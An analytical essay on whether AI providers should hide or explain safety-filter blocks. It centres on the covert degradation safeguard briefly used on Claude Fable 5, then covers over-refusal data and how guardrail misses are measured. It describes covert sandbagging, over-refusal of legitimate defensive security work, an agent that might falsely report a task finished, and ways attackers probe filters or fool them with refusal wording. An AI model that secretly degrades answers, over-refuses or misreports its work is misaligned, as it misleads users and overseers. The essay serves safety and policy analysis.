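Anthropic's terms already prohibited customers from using Claude to build competing models. In the revised card, Anthropic says it also worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally powerful systems without comparable safeguards. A spokesperson later added that, for national-security reasons, Anthropic didn't want Claude to help adversaries of the United States catch up, for example by optimising their chips (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, Fortune).

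Objections began within hours of the launch. Goldman (2026) collected many of them in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, also for Fortune. Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to the best models for his work in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology, described the policy as "secret sabotage" and thought it greatly strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour.

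Others objected to the restriction itself, so a visible notice does not address their complaints. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, complained that Anthropic would increase its power by using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging anyone else who tried to do the same. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, feared that the policy would hold back people developing AI for research on cancer or Alzheimer's.

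It does answer Lambert's other complaint, quoted in Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, that a model which becomes less intelligent without his knowledge is "categorically misaligned". Suppose a researcher asks Fable 5 for training code and the code runs slowly. The cause might be an error in the request, the limits of the model or the hidden safeguard. Even if the safeguard affects only 0.03 per cent of traffic, the researcher can't tell which answers it affected and may start to doubt all of them.

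Anthropic backed down on Wednesday 10 June, announcing that requests flagged for frontier model development would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 starting that week. Customers who call the model from their own software through the API would receive a reason for each refusal. Anthropic published the corrected system card on 11 June. A spokesperson said "We made the wrong tradeoff" and apologised.

Some press reports misdescribe what Anthropic withdrew. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* describes the hidden safeguard as quietly rerouting requests to a lesser model, and Quiroz-Gutierrez makes the same mistake. Anthropic had ruled out rerouting in the original passage and introduced it for these requests only when it reversed the policy.

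Fable 5's cybersecurity and biology safeguards were not hidden. Anthropic promised notices for both in the launch announcement, and at the time Goldman contrasted those open redirections with the covert one.

### Why Anthropic hid the safeguard

*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the statement in which Anthropic reversed its decision to hide the safeguards and explained why it had made that decision. Users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time to achieve. An invisible safeguard can be targeted more narrowly. Anthropic therefore expected to release the model sooner and with very few false positives.

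A notice that Opus 4.8 has taken over gives attackers feedback, because they can reword a request until the notice stops appearing. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how Anthropic prepares for this with a "safety margin" around the cybersecurity requests it wants to stop. Its classifiers deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless, so that an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary still reaches nothing dangerous. If attackers couldn't find the boundary, the provider could place it closer to the harmful requests and block fewer harmless ones from honest users.

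In the usual argument for silent denial, honest users give up information so that attackers learn less. Here, honest users would also get fewer mistaken interventions in return. Anthropic's later choices support the idea that visibility and precision conflict, at least at first. In the revised card, Anthropic acknowledges that it prioritized the visible classifiers' robustness and coverage over their precision in order to launch sooner.

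The argument depends on attackers being unable to recognise a weakened answer, but some of the work is easy to check. A developer can run training code and time it, though a slow result doesn't reveal the cause because a model's answers vary anyway. If ordinary answers contained working code 80 per cent of the time and weakened ones 60 per cent, an attacker comparing two wordings of a request would need about 80 answers to each to detect the difference with reasonable confidence. A notice would reveal the safeguard in one reply. Hiding the safeguard would therefore considerably slow the search for a wording that avoids it, but a company that can afford to train a frontier model can probably afford 160 answers for a task it cares about.

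A count of false positives also leaves out how much harm each one does. A user who sees a fallback can rephrase the request, use a different model or complain, but one who unknowingly gets a weakened answer may build on it. If a visible safeguard wrongly flagged 30 harmless requests in 100,000 and a hidden one only 3, the hidden one would do less harm overall only if each weakened answer did less than ten times as much harm as a visible fallback. The harm could easily be greater than that for a researcher who spends a month training a model with inferior code.

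Anthropic conceded in the statement withdrawing the policy that users should be able to see which safeguards apply to them and why, but it didn't retract the claim that hidden safeguards can be more precise.

### Whether visibility caused more false positives

After the reversal, a spokesperson warned Goldman that users might see more false positives while Anthropic refined the classifiers. Complaints increased over the following weeks, but most of the reported ones have other explanations.

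Fable 5 was unavailable for much of that time. On 12 June the US government placed export controls on both versions of the model, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone because it couldn't check users' nationality in real time. When Fable 5 returned on 1 July, NDTV Profit reported complaints from users whose questions about caterpillars, mitochondria and cancer research had triggered the safeguards. These are all biology questions, and the biology safeguard had been visible from the start.

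Anthropic says in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it intentionally launched the model with almost all biology requests blocked. Understanding AI reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a fallback on 10 June, before Anthropic had made the hidden safeguard visible. Anthropic retrained the biology classifier in August, and biology fallbacks fell by about 85 per cent in its own tests.

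Programmers also saw more interruptions in July because a new classifier flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic trained it after Amazon researchers reported that they had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. The export controls followed the same report. Anthropic maintains that the researchers exposed only routine defensive work that much weaker models could do too. The classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases.

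The cybersecurity classifiers already interrupted a good deal of programming at launch. When Anthropic ran Fable 5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of coding tasks, 20.9 per cent of the trials hit a safety refusal and continued with Opus 4.8. Fable 5 scored 84.3 per cent, compared with 88 per cent for Mythos 5 and 82.7 per cent for Opus 4.8. If a developer of training software saw more fallbacks in July, the cause could therefore have been the cybersecurity classifiers, the newly visible safeguard or both.

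Public evidence of how often the newly visible safeguard makes mistakes is indirect. By September 2026, Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* listed frontier model development among the three categories with the fewest false positives. Anthropic charges for early refusals in these categories. But it gives no error rate and has publicly described the hidden version's mistakes only as "very few", so nobody outside the company can compare the two versions.

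The billing rule suggests that a visible safeguard for this kind of request can become fairly precise within about three months. If so, hiding it mainly gained Anthropic an earlier release. The company has since kept such safeguards visible. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the later model Opus 5.5 has similar classifiers for frontier development and notifies users of every fallback, while Opus 5 has no fallback for these requests.

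### What the case shows about attackers

Anthropic published no measurement of how well attackers did against the hidden safeguard. The safeguard was in use for only a few days, and anyone who had read the system card knew to look for it.

The robustness results in the launch announcement concern the visible cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic paid outsiders to find weaknesses, and more than 1,000 hours of testing produced no universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a whole range of harmful behaviour. An outside partner tried harmful single requests with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none of the requests. However, the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief initial test.

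These results suggest that a safeguard can be hard to defeat even if users can see when it acts. They don't show how much the notices helped the testers, because nobody ran the same tests against a hidden version. The Amazon bypass came to light within three days of the launch, which fits Anthropic's point that people can probe visible safeguards, but Anthropic doesn't explain in its account whether the researchers used the notices to find it.

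### What providers return when they block a request

Anthropic now tells developers more about a block than it used to. When it introduced classifiers that could interrupt Claude 4 models, it returned only the stop reason "refusal". Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* now lists five categories, covering cybersecurity, biology, frontier model development, attempts to extract the model's reasoning, and other harms.

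Other large providers also disclose a good deal. The table draws on developer documentation from OpenAI and Microsoft, Google's *Safety settings* and Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters*.

| Provider | What a developer receives | What remains hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A "success" status with the stop reason "refusal", usually a category and a short explanation | The exact rule; sometimes the category too |
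| OpenAI | The error code "cyber_policy" after suspicious cybersecurity activity has led to a loss of access | The amount of activity that leads to the loss |
| Google, Gemini API | Error 400 with a code such as "safety", "jailbreak", "prohibited_content" or "blocklist" | Under "safety", whether the request or the answer triggered the filter |
| Google Cloud | A reason code for a blocked prompt | The reason itself, if the code is "other" or "unspecified" |
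| Microsoft, Azure | An error naming the category that triggered the filter | The words that triggered it |

Microsoft's reply to a blocked request is among the most informative. Its filters rate the severity of content in each risk category and block anything above a threshold, which customers can adjust. An attacker with an Azure account therefore learns which category caused the block and that the text exceeded a threshold they may have set themselves.

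An attacker who receives Google's "jailbreak" code learns that the filter recognised an attempt to get round the rules, while a "safety" code indicates that the block concerns the content of the request or the answer. An attacker would respond differently to each. In an older version of its interface, Google also supplies safety ratings with the model's answers. Developers who keep the default settings will see fewer of these blocks, because the adjustable filters are off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models.

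OpenAI's documentation describes action against accounts as well as single requests. If a customer's traffic shows enough suspicious cybersecurity activity, OpenAI may temporarily revoke access to certain models, with an error that mentions cybersecurity. The revocation can affect the whole organisation unless the customer gives OpenAI a separate identifier for each end user. For risky activity in biology or chemistry, OpenAI can block an identifier from all future GPT-5 requests, and returns an "identifier blocked" error. Both errors disclose that OpenAI has acted, but either may follow a series of requests, so an attacker can't easily tell which ones led to it.

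OpenAI also offers graded feedback to any developer who requests it. According to its *Safety best practices*, developers can get moderation scores along with a model's answer to help them filter their own applications. An attacker could use these scores to check whether the moderation model rates a new wording as less harmful, although the safeguards that block accounts may judge it differently.

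Among these interfaces, an Anthropic refusal without a category comes closest to silent denial. In a billing guide for Fable 5, Anthropic explains that a classifier block and a refusal by the model itself have the same stop reason, and that the category shows which classifier acted. The category field is empty when a refusal doesn't fit any named category, so it can be unclear whether a guardrail or the model declined. Google Cloud's "other" and "unspecified" codes come next. They conceal the reason but still confirm the block, because Google Cloud returns an empty feedback field for prompts it hasn't blocked.

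Neither of these is a uniform refusal, because technical failures look different. Anthropic reports rate limits, overloads and server errors separately. Its fallback depends on this, because only a classifier block sends a request to the second model. A customer's software that handles the switch itself therefore has to recognise such a block. Outside testers also use the labels. Evaluation software from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) records the category of each refusal.

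A company that builds a chatbot on one of these services can still show its customers the same refusal in place of every code. But an attacker could open a developer account with the same provider and test wordings there. If the same filter applied with the same settings, the attacker would see the reasons that the company hides from its customers.

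## What unexplained refusals cost legitimate users

A company that hides its provider's refusal codes from attackers also hides the reason for a refusal from honest customers. Researchers have measured how much people dislike different kinds of refusal and how often models refuse legitimate requests. Some of the other harms, particularly those of a block that looks like a technical fault, have to be inferred.

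### How people rate different refusals

In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 480 people in the United States each rate chatbot replies to eight questions, for a total of 3,840 ratings. The questions were neutral, but a short scenario gave the person asking either a harmless or a malicious motive. For example, someone asking about experiments with household chemicals might be a science teacher planning a lesson or a person hoping to cause dangerous reactions.

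Half the participants received full answers when their motive was harmless and some form of refusal when it was malicious. For the other half it was the reverse. GPT-4o had written the replies in advance in five styles:

- a direct refusal, which declines in a short sentence
- an explained refusal, which declines and gives a reason
- a redirection, which declines and offers something related but safer
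- partial compliance, which gives a deliberately vague answer without admitting that anything is missing
- full compliance

Participants rated each reply from 1 to 7. The table shows the average ratings, calculated from the published regression.

| Response | Satisfaction | Transparency | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 5.52 | 5.35 | 2.30 |
| Partial compliance | 4.11 | 4.41 | 3.41 |
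| Explained refusal | 2.84 | 4.25 | 4.61 |
| Redirection | 2.78 | 3.58 | 4.57 |
| Direct refusal | 2.07 | 2.72 | 5.15 |

Explaining a refusal raised satisfaction by 0.77 points, which closed 22 per cent of the gap between a direct refusal and a full answer. It closed 58 per cent of the gap in transparency but only 19 per cent of the gap in frustration. Satisfaction rose by about the same amount whether the participant's motive was harmless or malicious.

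People mainly wanted the answer, and a reason was a poor substitute. An unexplained refusal lowered satisfaction by 3.45 points and an explained one by 2.68. By this measure, users as a whole would be no worse off without explanations if hiding them let the provider make at least 22 per cent fewer mistaken blocks. This gives some support to hiding reasons in order to block fewer harmless requests, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.

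But satisfaction with a reply is a narrow measure of the harm to users. Participants were playing a role and couldn't respond or try again, so their ratings don't show whether an explanation would have helped them get what they needed.

The ratings for partial compliance show how misleading this measure can be. Partial compliance is a form of silent degradation, and Zheng and colleagues recommend it because participants preferred it to every open refusal. Participants even rated it slightly more transparent than an explained refusal, although it was the only response designed to hide that the chatbot was withholding something. But unlike the researchers who protested about Fable 5, they didn't have to rely on the vague answers.

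### Safety refusals and technical refusals

Visitors to the website Chatbot Arena type a prompt, see replies from two models and vote for the better one or declare a tie. In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, Pasch (2025) analysed 49,938 of these comparisons, each based on a single prompt. Pasch labelled 3,500 replies by hand and used them to train a classifier that separated ethical refusals, which concern safety, legality or propriety, from technical ones, in which the model lacks some ability or information, such as the current price of gold. The classifier was right 88 per cent of the time on replies held back for testing.

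| Reply | Share of comparisons won | Share won against an ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 36% | – |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 4% |

Pasch found that a technical refusal lowered a reply's chance of winning by 21 percentage points and an ethical refusal lowered it by 37, after adjusting for the models and for the length and relevance of the replies.

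The penalty for ethical refusals was smaller when the request was plainly objectionable. Ethical refusals won 11 per cent of the time if OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged the prompt and 7 per cent if it hadn't. They won 15 per cent of the time for prompts about illegal activity. But 70 per cent of ethical refusals were responses to prompts that the tool had not flagged, including requests for jokes and for ways to cheat in video games.

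Longer refusals also did better, with a win rate 9 percentage points higher for each standard deviation of length. Refusals closer in meaning to the prompt gained 1.6 points for each standard deviation of similarity. A uniform refusal can't have either advantage, because it is usually short and has to fit every request.

Users mind technical refusals less than ethical ones, but that doesn't establish that they would mind safety refusals less if providers made them sound technical. The two types of refusal follow different kinds of questions, and someone who asks a chatbot for today's gold price may half expect it to fail. Disguising a safety refusal as a technical one would also give the user a false belief about what the system can do.

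Users who receive an unexplained refusal have to guess the reason, and they can often do so from their own question. Pasch's example of an ethical refusal is "I'm sorry, I cannot help with that request", in reply to a question about hacking a computer. Only the question makes this look like a safety refusal. The same reply to a question about mitochondria would be baffling. A uniform refusal therefore hides the general reason best from people whose harmless questions triggered a filter by mistake. Someone asking for malware already knows why a provider might object, although they may not know which layer stopped them.

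### Whether a reason would let users fix their requests

One of the main arguments for explaining refusals is that honest users could then correct their requests. A study of people defending computer networks suggests that this may not be easy.

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale et al., 2026) examined 2,390 conversations from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live systems against attacks by professionals. All the requests were legitimate. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, all from 2024. The study covers refusals in the models' replies, with no separate guardrail.

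The models refused 12.2 per cent of the requests. They refused 30.5 per cent of those that contained words such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell", 2.72 times the rate for the others (11.2 per cent). Refusal rates were highest for requests to secure a system's settings (43.8 per cent) and analyse malware (34.3 per cent). The models refused no requests to analyse logs.

These rates are probably too high. The researchers detected refusals by searching for set phrases, including "potentially malicious" and "could be used for", which a helpful answer about malware might easily contain. Three of them read 200 replies, including 100 that the software had marked as refusals, and agreed that only 65 of those were. Campbell and colleagues treat their rates as upper bounds and think the patterns hold. But if the false alarms are mostly in replies about exploits and malware, as seems likely, the 2.72-fold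 difference is inflated too.

The students sometimes said that they were on the defending team or that the exercise was authorised. The models refused 21.8 per cent of the requests in which they did so and 11.6 per cent of the rest. Those requests may have been more sensitive to begin with, so the researchers had a model rewrite refused prompts to omit the statement but keep the technical content. The refusal rate fell to 13.7 per cent.

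This is better evidence that the statement itself did harm, but it isn't conclusive. The published rates imply that somewhat over 100 prompts stated authorisation, so the fall amounts to roughly ten prompts. Some of those might have succeeded if the researchers had resent them unchanged, but they don't report that comparison. The study's most striking figure, a 50 per cent refusal rate for prompts with both a sensitive word and a statement of authorisation, seems to be based on about ten prompts.

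Suppose a student in a competition asks how a piece of malware survives a restart, and the model declines, truthfully explaining that answering might help an attacker. The student would naturally reply that the competition is authorised. If the study is right, this reply makes another refusal more likely, so even a true explanation would lead the student to make the wrong correction.

A more precise reason might help, but the provider may not have one to give. Campbell and colleagues tried to predict refusals from the sensitive words and statements of authorisation in prompts, and did little better than chance (0.57 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). They reached 0.83 using a numerical representation of each prompt's overall meaning. If a refusal depends on the meaning of the whole request, a message attributing it to a single word would often mislead the user.

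The corrections that do work also create a problem for the provider, because a defender who rewords a question until it gets through is doing what an adaptive attacker does, and advice that helps one helps the other. The study didn't observe how users responded to explanations, so it can't show how often explanations would fail. It does suggest that explanations would most reliably help in a more modest way, by telling users that the content caused the refusal, so they can stop waiting for the system to recover and use another tool.

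### When a block looks like a fault

Most software that depends on an online service tries again after a temporary fault, so it will also resend a blocked request if the provider makes the block look like an outage. Suppose a program sends a document for analysis and resends it up to five times, waiting 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 seconds between attempts. A block disguised as a fault leads to six requests and a delay of at least 31 seconds, whereas the program would stop after one request if the block were labelled.

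If the document contains 50,000 tokens (the units of text providers charge for) and the price is $5 per million tokens, each request costs 25 cents and all six cost $1.50. Whether the customer pays depends on the provider's billing rules.

Retries can also make an honest customer look like an attacker. If the provider suspended accounts after 50 flagged requests, nine blocked documents would trigger a suspension, because the program would send each one six times. A person might notice the problem after the second document, but a program running overnight would keep going.

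These figures are illustrative. Such delays are well documented in computer networks, as in Benie's test of dropped connections. The spending and the risk of suspension are inferences from how retries and account limits work.

Automated agents add the risk that nobody notices the failure. Campbell and colleagues describe an agent that must detect an intrusion, analyse the malware and secure the affected machine. If the model refuses one of these steps, they argue, the agent could leave the machine exposed and still report that it had finished. They didn't test this, since all their data came from single exchanges with people. The scenario is plausible, though, and disguising the block would make the problem worse. A developer can program an agent to stop and call a person when a safeguard blocks a step, but only if the agent can recognise the block. An agent that sees a timeout may reasonably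 skip the step or try again later.

Users who mistake a disguised block for an outage also have no reason to use an appeals process, such as the one OpenAI offers by email or through its support service. The company says in *Transparency and content moderation* that it "may notify" people of action against their content or activity, with reasons.

In October 2023 Danny Mekić, a Dutch entrepreneur and doctoral student who paid for an X subscription, posted criticism of the European Commission on the platform. X then hid his account from search suggestions without telling him. In November it told him that automated systems looking for posts associated with child sexual exploitation had restricted the account. By the time X identified the post that triggered the restriction, in January 2024, it had reviewed the case and lifted the restriction, and Mekić had gone to court.

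### The legal duty to give reasons

Mekić relied on Article 17 of the Digital Services Act, a 2022 European Union law. The article applies to hosting services, which store information provided by their users. A service must give a user a "clear and specific statement of reasons" when it removes their content, makes it less visible or suspends their account because the content is illegal or breaks the service's rules. The statement must cover the facts behind the decision, any use of automated tools and how the user can challenge the decision.

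The duty doesn't apply if the provider has no contact details for the user. The law, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, also exempts "deceptive high-volume commercial content". This exemption covers the most familiar case for silence, in which a spammer would use the explanation to get past the filter. It doesn't cover adaptive attackers who aren't advertising anything.

Mekić brought his claim under the European small claims procedure and represented himself (order of the Court of Amsterdam, 2024). On 5 July 2024 the court ruled that X had breached Article 17 by silently hiding his account, and had also breached Article 12, which requires a single point of contact for users (Golunova (2024), in *District Court of Amsterdam rules that X has violated the DSA*). Leerssen (2024), in *The DSA's first shadow banning case*, believes this was the first ruling on shadow banning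 under Article 17 and the first award of damages under the Act.

Techdirt, an American technology blog, objected that the law forces websites to explain themselves to trolls and in effect outlaws shadow banning, even of malicious users. The objection is fair, because the law's exception is narrow. A harasser who learns of a restriction can open a new account just as a spammer can, but platforms may hide the restriction only from the spammer. Mekić's case also shows why legislators might accept that drawback. An automated system had wrongly linked a political post to child abuse, and he couldn't have corrected the mistake without knowing about it.

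How the Act applies to AI assistants is less clear. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine", making it the first generative AI service subject to the Act's strictest rules, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as 'very large online search engine' in the EU*. The additional duties begin in January 2027 and include risk assessments and independent audits. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) say in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that these duties will cover ChatGPT's search function, but that it is an open question whether the Commission will ever designate the chat function separately.

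The designation doesn't settle whether Article 17 applies, because that article covers hosting services. Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA* reports that ChatGPT already had to meet the Act's general obligations for online platforms and search engines. Parts of ChatGPT resemble an online platform, which is a type of hosting service. Users can share content and publish customised chatbots in a store, and OpenAI lists removal from that store among its possible sanctions. If OpenAI removed a European user's chatbot for breaking its rules, Article 17 would probably require it to give reasons.

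The article fits a single blocked prompt much less well, because the guardrail withholds text the model would have written, while the user's own words usually stay visible. A lawyer could argue that a refusal suspends the service "in part", which the article also covers, but then every ordinary refusal would need a statement of reasons. A provider in Europe can therefore probably give uniform refusals to individual prompts, but would take a much greater legal risk by silently suspending an account.

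### General explanations and verified users

A provider can give everyone a general reason for a refusal without disclosing the exact rule, or give a detailed reason only to people whose identity and purpose it has checked.

Zheng and colleagues' experiment offers some support for giving users general reasons for a refusal. The explanations improved satisfaction and transparency, and they could not have revealed any filter's rules because GPT-4o wrote them from the question alone. No group received more specific explanations, which might have satisfied users more.

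Giving a general reason can also avoid many of the problems that a disguised block causes. For example, the provider could use one message for both guardrail blocks and model refusals: "We declined this request because of its content. Sending it again won't help, but you can ask for a review." Users would know that the service was working, and programs could stop resending the request. An attacker still couldn't tell from the message whether the guardrail or the model had declined it.

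The attacker would learn that the failure wasn't an outage, but could easily find that out anyway by sending a harmless question at the same time and seeing whether it gets an answer. Few honest users would think to run this test, so disguising blocks as faults deceives them more than it deceives attackers. The case for hiding whether the guardrail or the model declined is stronger, provided the disguise works. With ordinary blocking methods, Hackett and Garraghan could tell the two apart almost every time, so a provider using those methods reveals little by naming the guardrail.

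Giving verified users detailed reasons would suit people like the network defenders, who need to know more than the general category of a refusal. *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026) proposes treating authorisation as a signal from the system instead of text in a prompt. Anyone can type that they are on the defending team, so a model has good reason to give the claim little weight. A credential that the provider has checked is harder to fake. Besides giving verified users reasons, the provider could relax the filter for them, which would address the cause of the mistaken refusals.

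Campbell proposes this but reports no test of it. The competition study shows that statements in the prompt don't work, which is a reason to try something else but not evidence that verified access would succeed. An attacker could steal or buy a verified account, and if one verified user publishes a detailed explanation, it helps every attacker until the provider changes the filter.

Verification also takes time and favours people with an employer to vouch for them. A security company could probably arrange it in advance. The students could do so only if the competition's organisers registered their accounts before the attacks began. A small business that discovers an intrusion on a Sunday night would get only the general message.

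## How silent denial affects the counting of missed and mistaken blocks

A provider needs to know how many harmful requests its guardrail misses and how many harmless ones it blocks. Silent denial makes both harder to count. Outsiders lose the most information, but the provider loses some too if its logs contain the uniform reply without its cause.

### How a model can hide a filter's misses

Suppose testers send a chatbot 1,000 harmful requests. The input filter blocks 450 of them, the model refuses another 540, and 10 get a harmful answer. If the filter's blocks look the same as the model's refusals, the testers see 990 refusals and conclude that the system stops 99 per cent of harmful requests. But the filter missed 550 requests, or 55 per cent, and the model refused all but 10 of those.

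The 99 per cent figure is the right one for someone who only wants to know whether the chatbot is safe today. Hu, Park and colleagues (2026) score complete systems this way in *Choosing Where and How to Moderate*, counting how often users see a harmful reply and how often they see a useful one, whichever component was responsible.

The overall figure of 99 per cent becomes misleading when the provider replaces the model, because it cannot be used to predict how many harmful requests will succeed with the new one. Suppose the new model is faster but refuses only 80 per cent of the harmful requests that reach it, compared with 98 per cent for the old one. The filter still lets 550 through, but 110 of them now succeed, ten times as many as before. If the new model refused none, all 550 would succeed.

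The number of blocks can also overstate the filter's contribution. If the old model would have refused the 450 blocked requests at the same rate as the others, removing the filter would have added only about eight successes. Testers have to send the same requests with the filter switched off to measure its contribution.

### The guardrail's share of the refusals

The August 2026 study *0%, 45%, or 99%* measured a guardrail's share of refusals, which is the number of its blocks divided by the total number of blocks and model refusals. The study's main comparison used WildGuard, an open, text-only guardrail, in front of two open models.

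| What the guardrail read | Blocks per 100 prompts | Model refusals per 100 prompts | Guardrail's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A harmless placeholder, because the request was in an image | 0 | All the refusals | 0% |
| A disguised request, as the attacker sent it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

The last condition can't occur in a real service, because an attacker who disguises a request doesn't also supply the plain version. Researchers can create it by accident, since their test data often contain both versions. In this comparison, giving the guardrail the plain version cut the attack success rate from 25–48 per cent to 1 per cent. Such a result, if published, would greatly overstate the protection a customer gets.

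The study also shows that how protective a guardrail appears can depend on the model it is paired with. When requests were placed in images, attacks on one model succeeded 6 per cent of the time without a guardrail and 4 per cent with either of two text-only guardrails. Both guardrails had blocked nothing, so the low success rate was not evidence that they worked. On a more compliant model, attacks succeeded 60 per cent of the time without a guardrail, and 59 and 61 per cent with the same two. A guardrail that could read images reduced the rate to 2 per cent.

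The researchers could count blocks separately from the model's own refusals because the guardrail marked each block with a fixed sentence, which they could match exactly. A blocked request never reached the model, so no request could count as both a block and a model refusal. Searching for similar wording would have counted some of the model's refusals as blocks. The method needs no new queries, so it works on any earlier experiment that used such a marker and kept the replies.

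A true uniform refusal would defeat this method. If the model's refusals carried the same sentence as the filter's blocks, the search would count both as blocks and find 990 in the example above. If the model wrote a fresh refusal for each block, as a good disguise requires, the search would have no fixed sentence to find. The provider would then have to record the cause separately when the block happens. Outsiders would have to infer it from side channels, and they could infer less as the disguise improved.

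### Refusal wording that misleads filters

Without a record of the cause, a provider or an outside auditor might use software that looks for refusals in the replies. The results may be unreliable. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) found that safety filters tend to treat refusal-like wording as a sign that a reply is harmless, even when the rest of it is harmful.

Researchers tested nine guardrails from six families on replies already labelled as harmful. They tried adding three short refusal sentences to each reply, without changing the harmful content, and counted how often at least one of them changed the guardrail's verdict from harmful to harmless. In the main test of 282 replies, this happened for 4.9 to 37.7 per cent, depending on the guardrail. The highest figure on a second set of replies was 59.4 per cent.

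WildGuard was the most affected. It initially flagged about 190 of the 282 harmful replies, and adding a refusal reversed about 106 of those verdicts. Adding unrelated or neutral sentences reversed only about two, so the extra text alone doesn't explain the effect.

WildGuard's sensitivity to refusals probably comes from its training data, which contain 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts, all labelled "unharmful". A guardrail trained on these examples can learn to look for the refusal and ignore what follows. Two guardrails trained on more varied safe replies were hardly more sensitive to refusals than to neutral sentences, but they differ from WildGuard in other ways, so this comparison doesn't prove that the training data are the cause.

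Feng and colleagues reduced the problem by identifying the internal components most involved in the mistake and switching them off, without retraining. Across seven guardrails, the average share of reversed verdicts fell from 16.4 to 3.4 per cent, and accuracy on unaltered replies hardly changed.

An automated audit that searches for refusals can make the same mistake as these guardrails by counting a reply that declines and then answers anyway as a successful defence. If the output filter passed the reply for the same reason, the audit will not catch the filter's error. Silent denial can also produce such mixed replies itself. When an output filter interrupts an answer and adds the stock refusal, the audit records a block even though the user may already have read something harmful.

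Searching replies for refusal phrases can also overcount refusals, as it did in Campbell and colleagues' study of network defenders. An auditor should therefore check separately whether a reply declines and whether it contains anything harmful, and have people read a sample of both kinds.

### Block rates and error rates

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report that Anthropic's classifiers flagged 0.05 per cent of live traffic in a month-long trial. Anywhere from none to all of the flagged requests could have been harmless, so mistaken blocks made up at most 0.05 per cent of traffic. The figure puts no limit on misses, because a filter that was switched off would flag nothing and miss every harmful request.

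Cunningham and colleagues looked for misses by having people attack the system about 198,000 times over an estimated 1,736 hours. The testers found one serious weakness, defined as a technique that drew sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

Attack results like these can also hide a filter's misses, because they count only harmful answers from the complete system. In an earlier comparison, testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts on an older design and 2 in 226,000 attempts on a newer one. But the two designs protected different models, which may explain some of the difference. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is small, because previous work found that a system's robustness depends mainly on its classifiers. The newer design also flagged about half as much traffic, 0.038 per cent compared with 0.073 per cent. Testers found only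 two weaknesses in the newer design, so the difference in attack results could be chance, but there is no sign that flagging less traffic led to more misses.

### Sampling the requests that passed

To estimate misses in ordinary traffic, someone has to examine requests that the filter let through. *Persona Guardrail* describes how Uber has a stronger model judge a sample of interactions without seeing the guardrail's decision. Reviewers then examine the cases where the two disagree. They also examine some where the two agree, because both can be wrong about the same request.

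Finding no misses in a sample doesn't mean there are none. Suppose reviewers read 3,000 randomly chosen requests that passed the filter, and none is harmful. The highest miss rate *p* that is still plausible, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, is the one for which

(1 − *p*)<sup>3000</sup> = 0.05.

This gives a *p* of about 0.1 per cent, or roughly three divided by the sample size. If a million requests passed, the filter may have missed up to about 1,000 harmful ones. If it also blocked 500 requests, all of them harmful, it may have missed as many as two-thirds of the harmful requests it received. To lower the limit to 10 misses in a million, reviewers would have to read about 300,000 requests without finding a harmful one.

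They can save work by concentrating on the requests most likely to be misses. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), a study of rules for detecting security threats, used a version of this method to check its own classifier. The researchers divided the cases the classifier had rejected into four groups and labelled 15 from each by hand. They then multiplied each group's error rate by its size and added up the results.

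For a guardrail, one useful group to review is the requests that the filter passed but the model refused. In the example of 1,000 harmful requests, this group contains 540 of the filter's 550 misses. Suppose the filter passes a million requests and the model refuses 5,000 of them. Reviewers read 500 of the refused requests and find that 100 are harmful, which suggests about 1,000 misses in that group. They also read 3,000 of the other 995,000 and find no harmful ones, so there may be up to 1,000 more misses there. After reading 3,500 requests, they can estimate the total at roughly 1,000 to 2,000. But reviewers can identify the refused group only if the logs distinguish a model refusal from a block.

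Privacy also limits reviewers, because they have to read what people wrote. Uber keeps only a sample of the content, removes or reduces personal details, restricts access and deletes the sample after a set period. A later auditor may find the counts but not the conversations needed to check them.

### Complaints as a source of information

A provider can sample its blocked requests in the same way to estimate false positives, but users often report them first. Vaughan (2026), in *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis*, describes months of complaints on the public issue tracker for Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding tool. On 9 July 2026, a new version began to treat routine uploads of code to private repositories as attempts to steal data. According to Vaughan, OpenAI reversed the change within four days.

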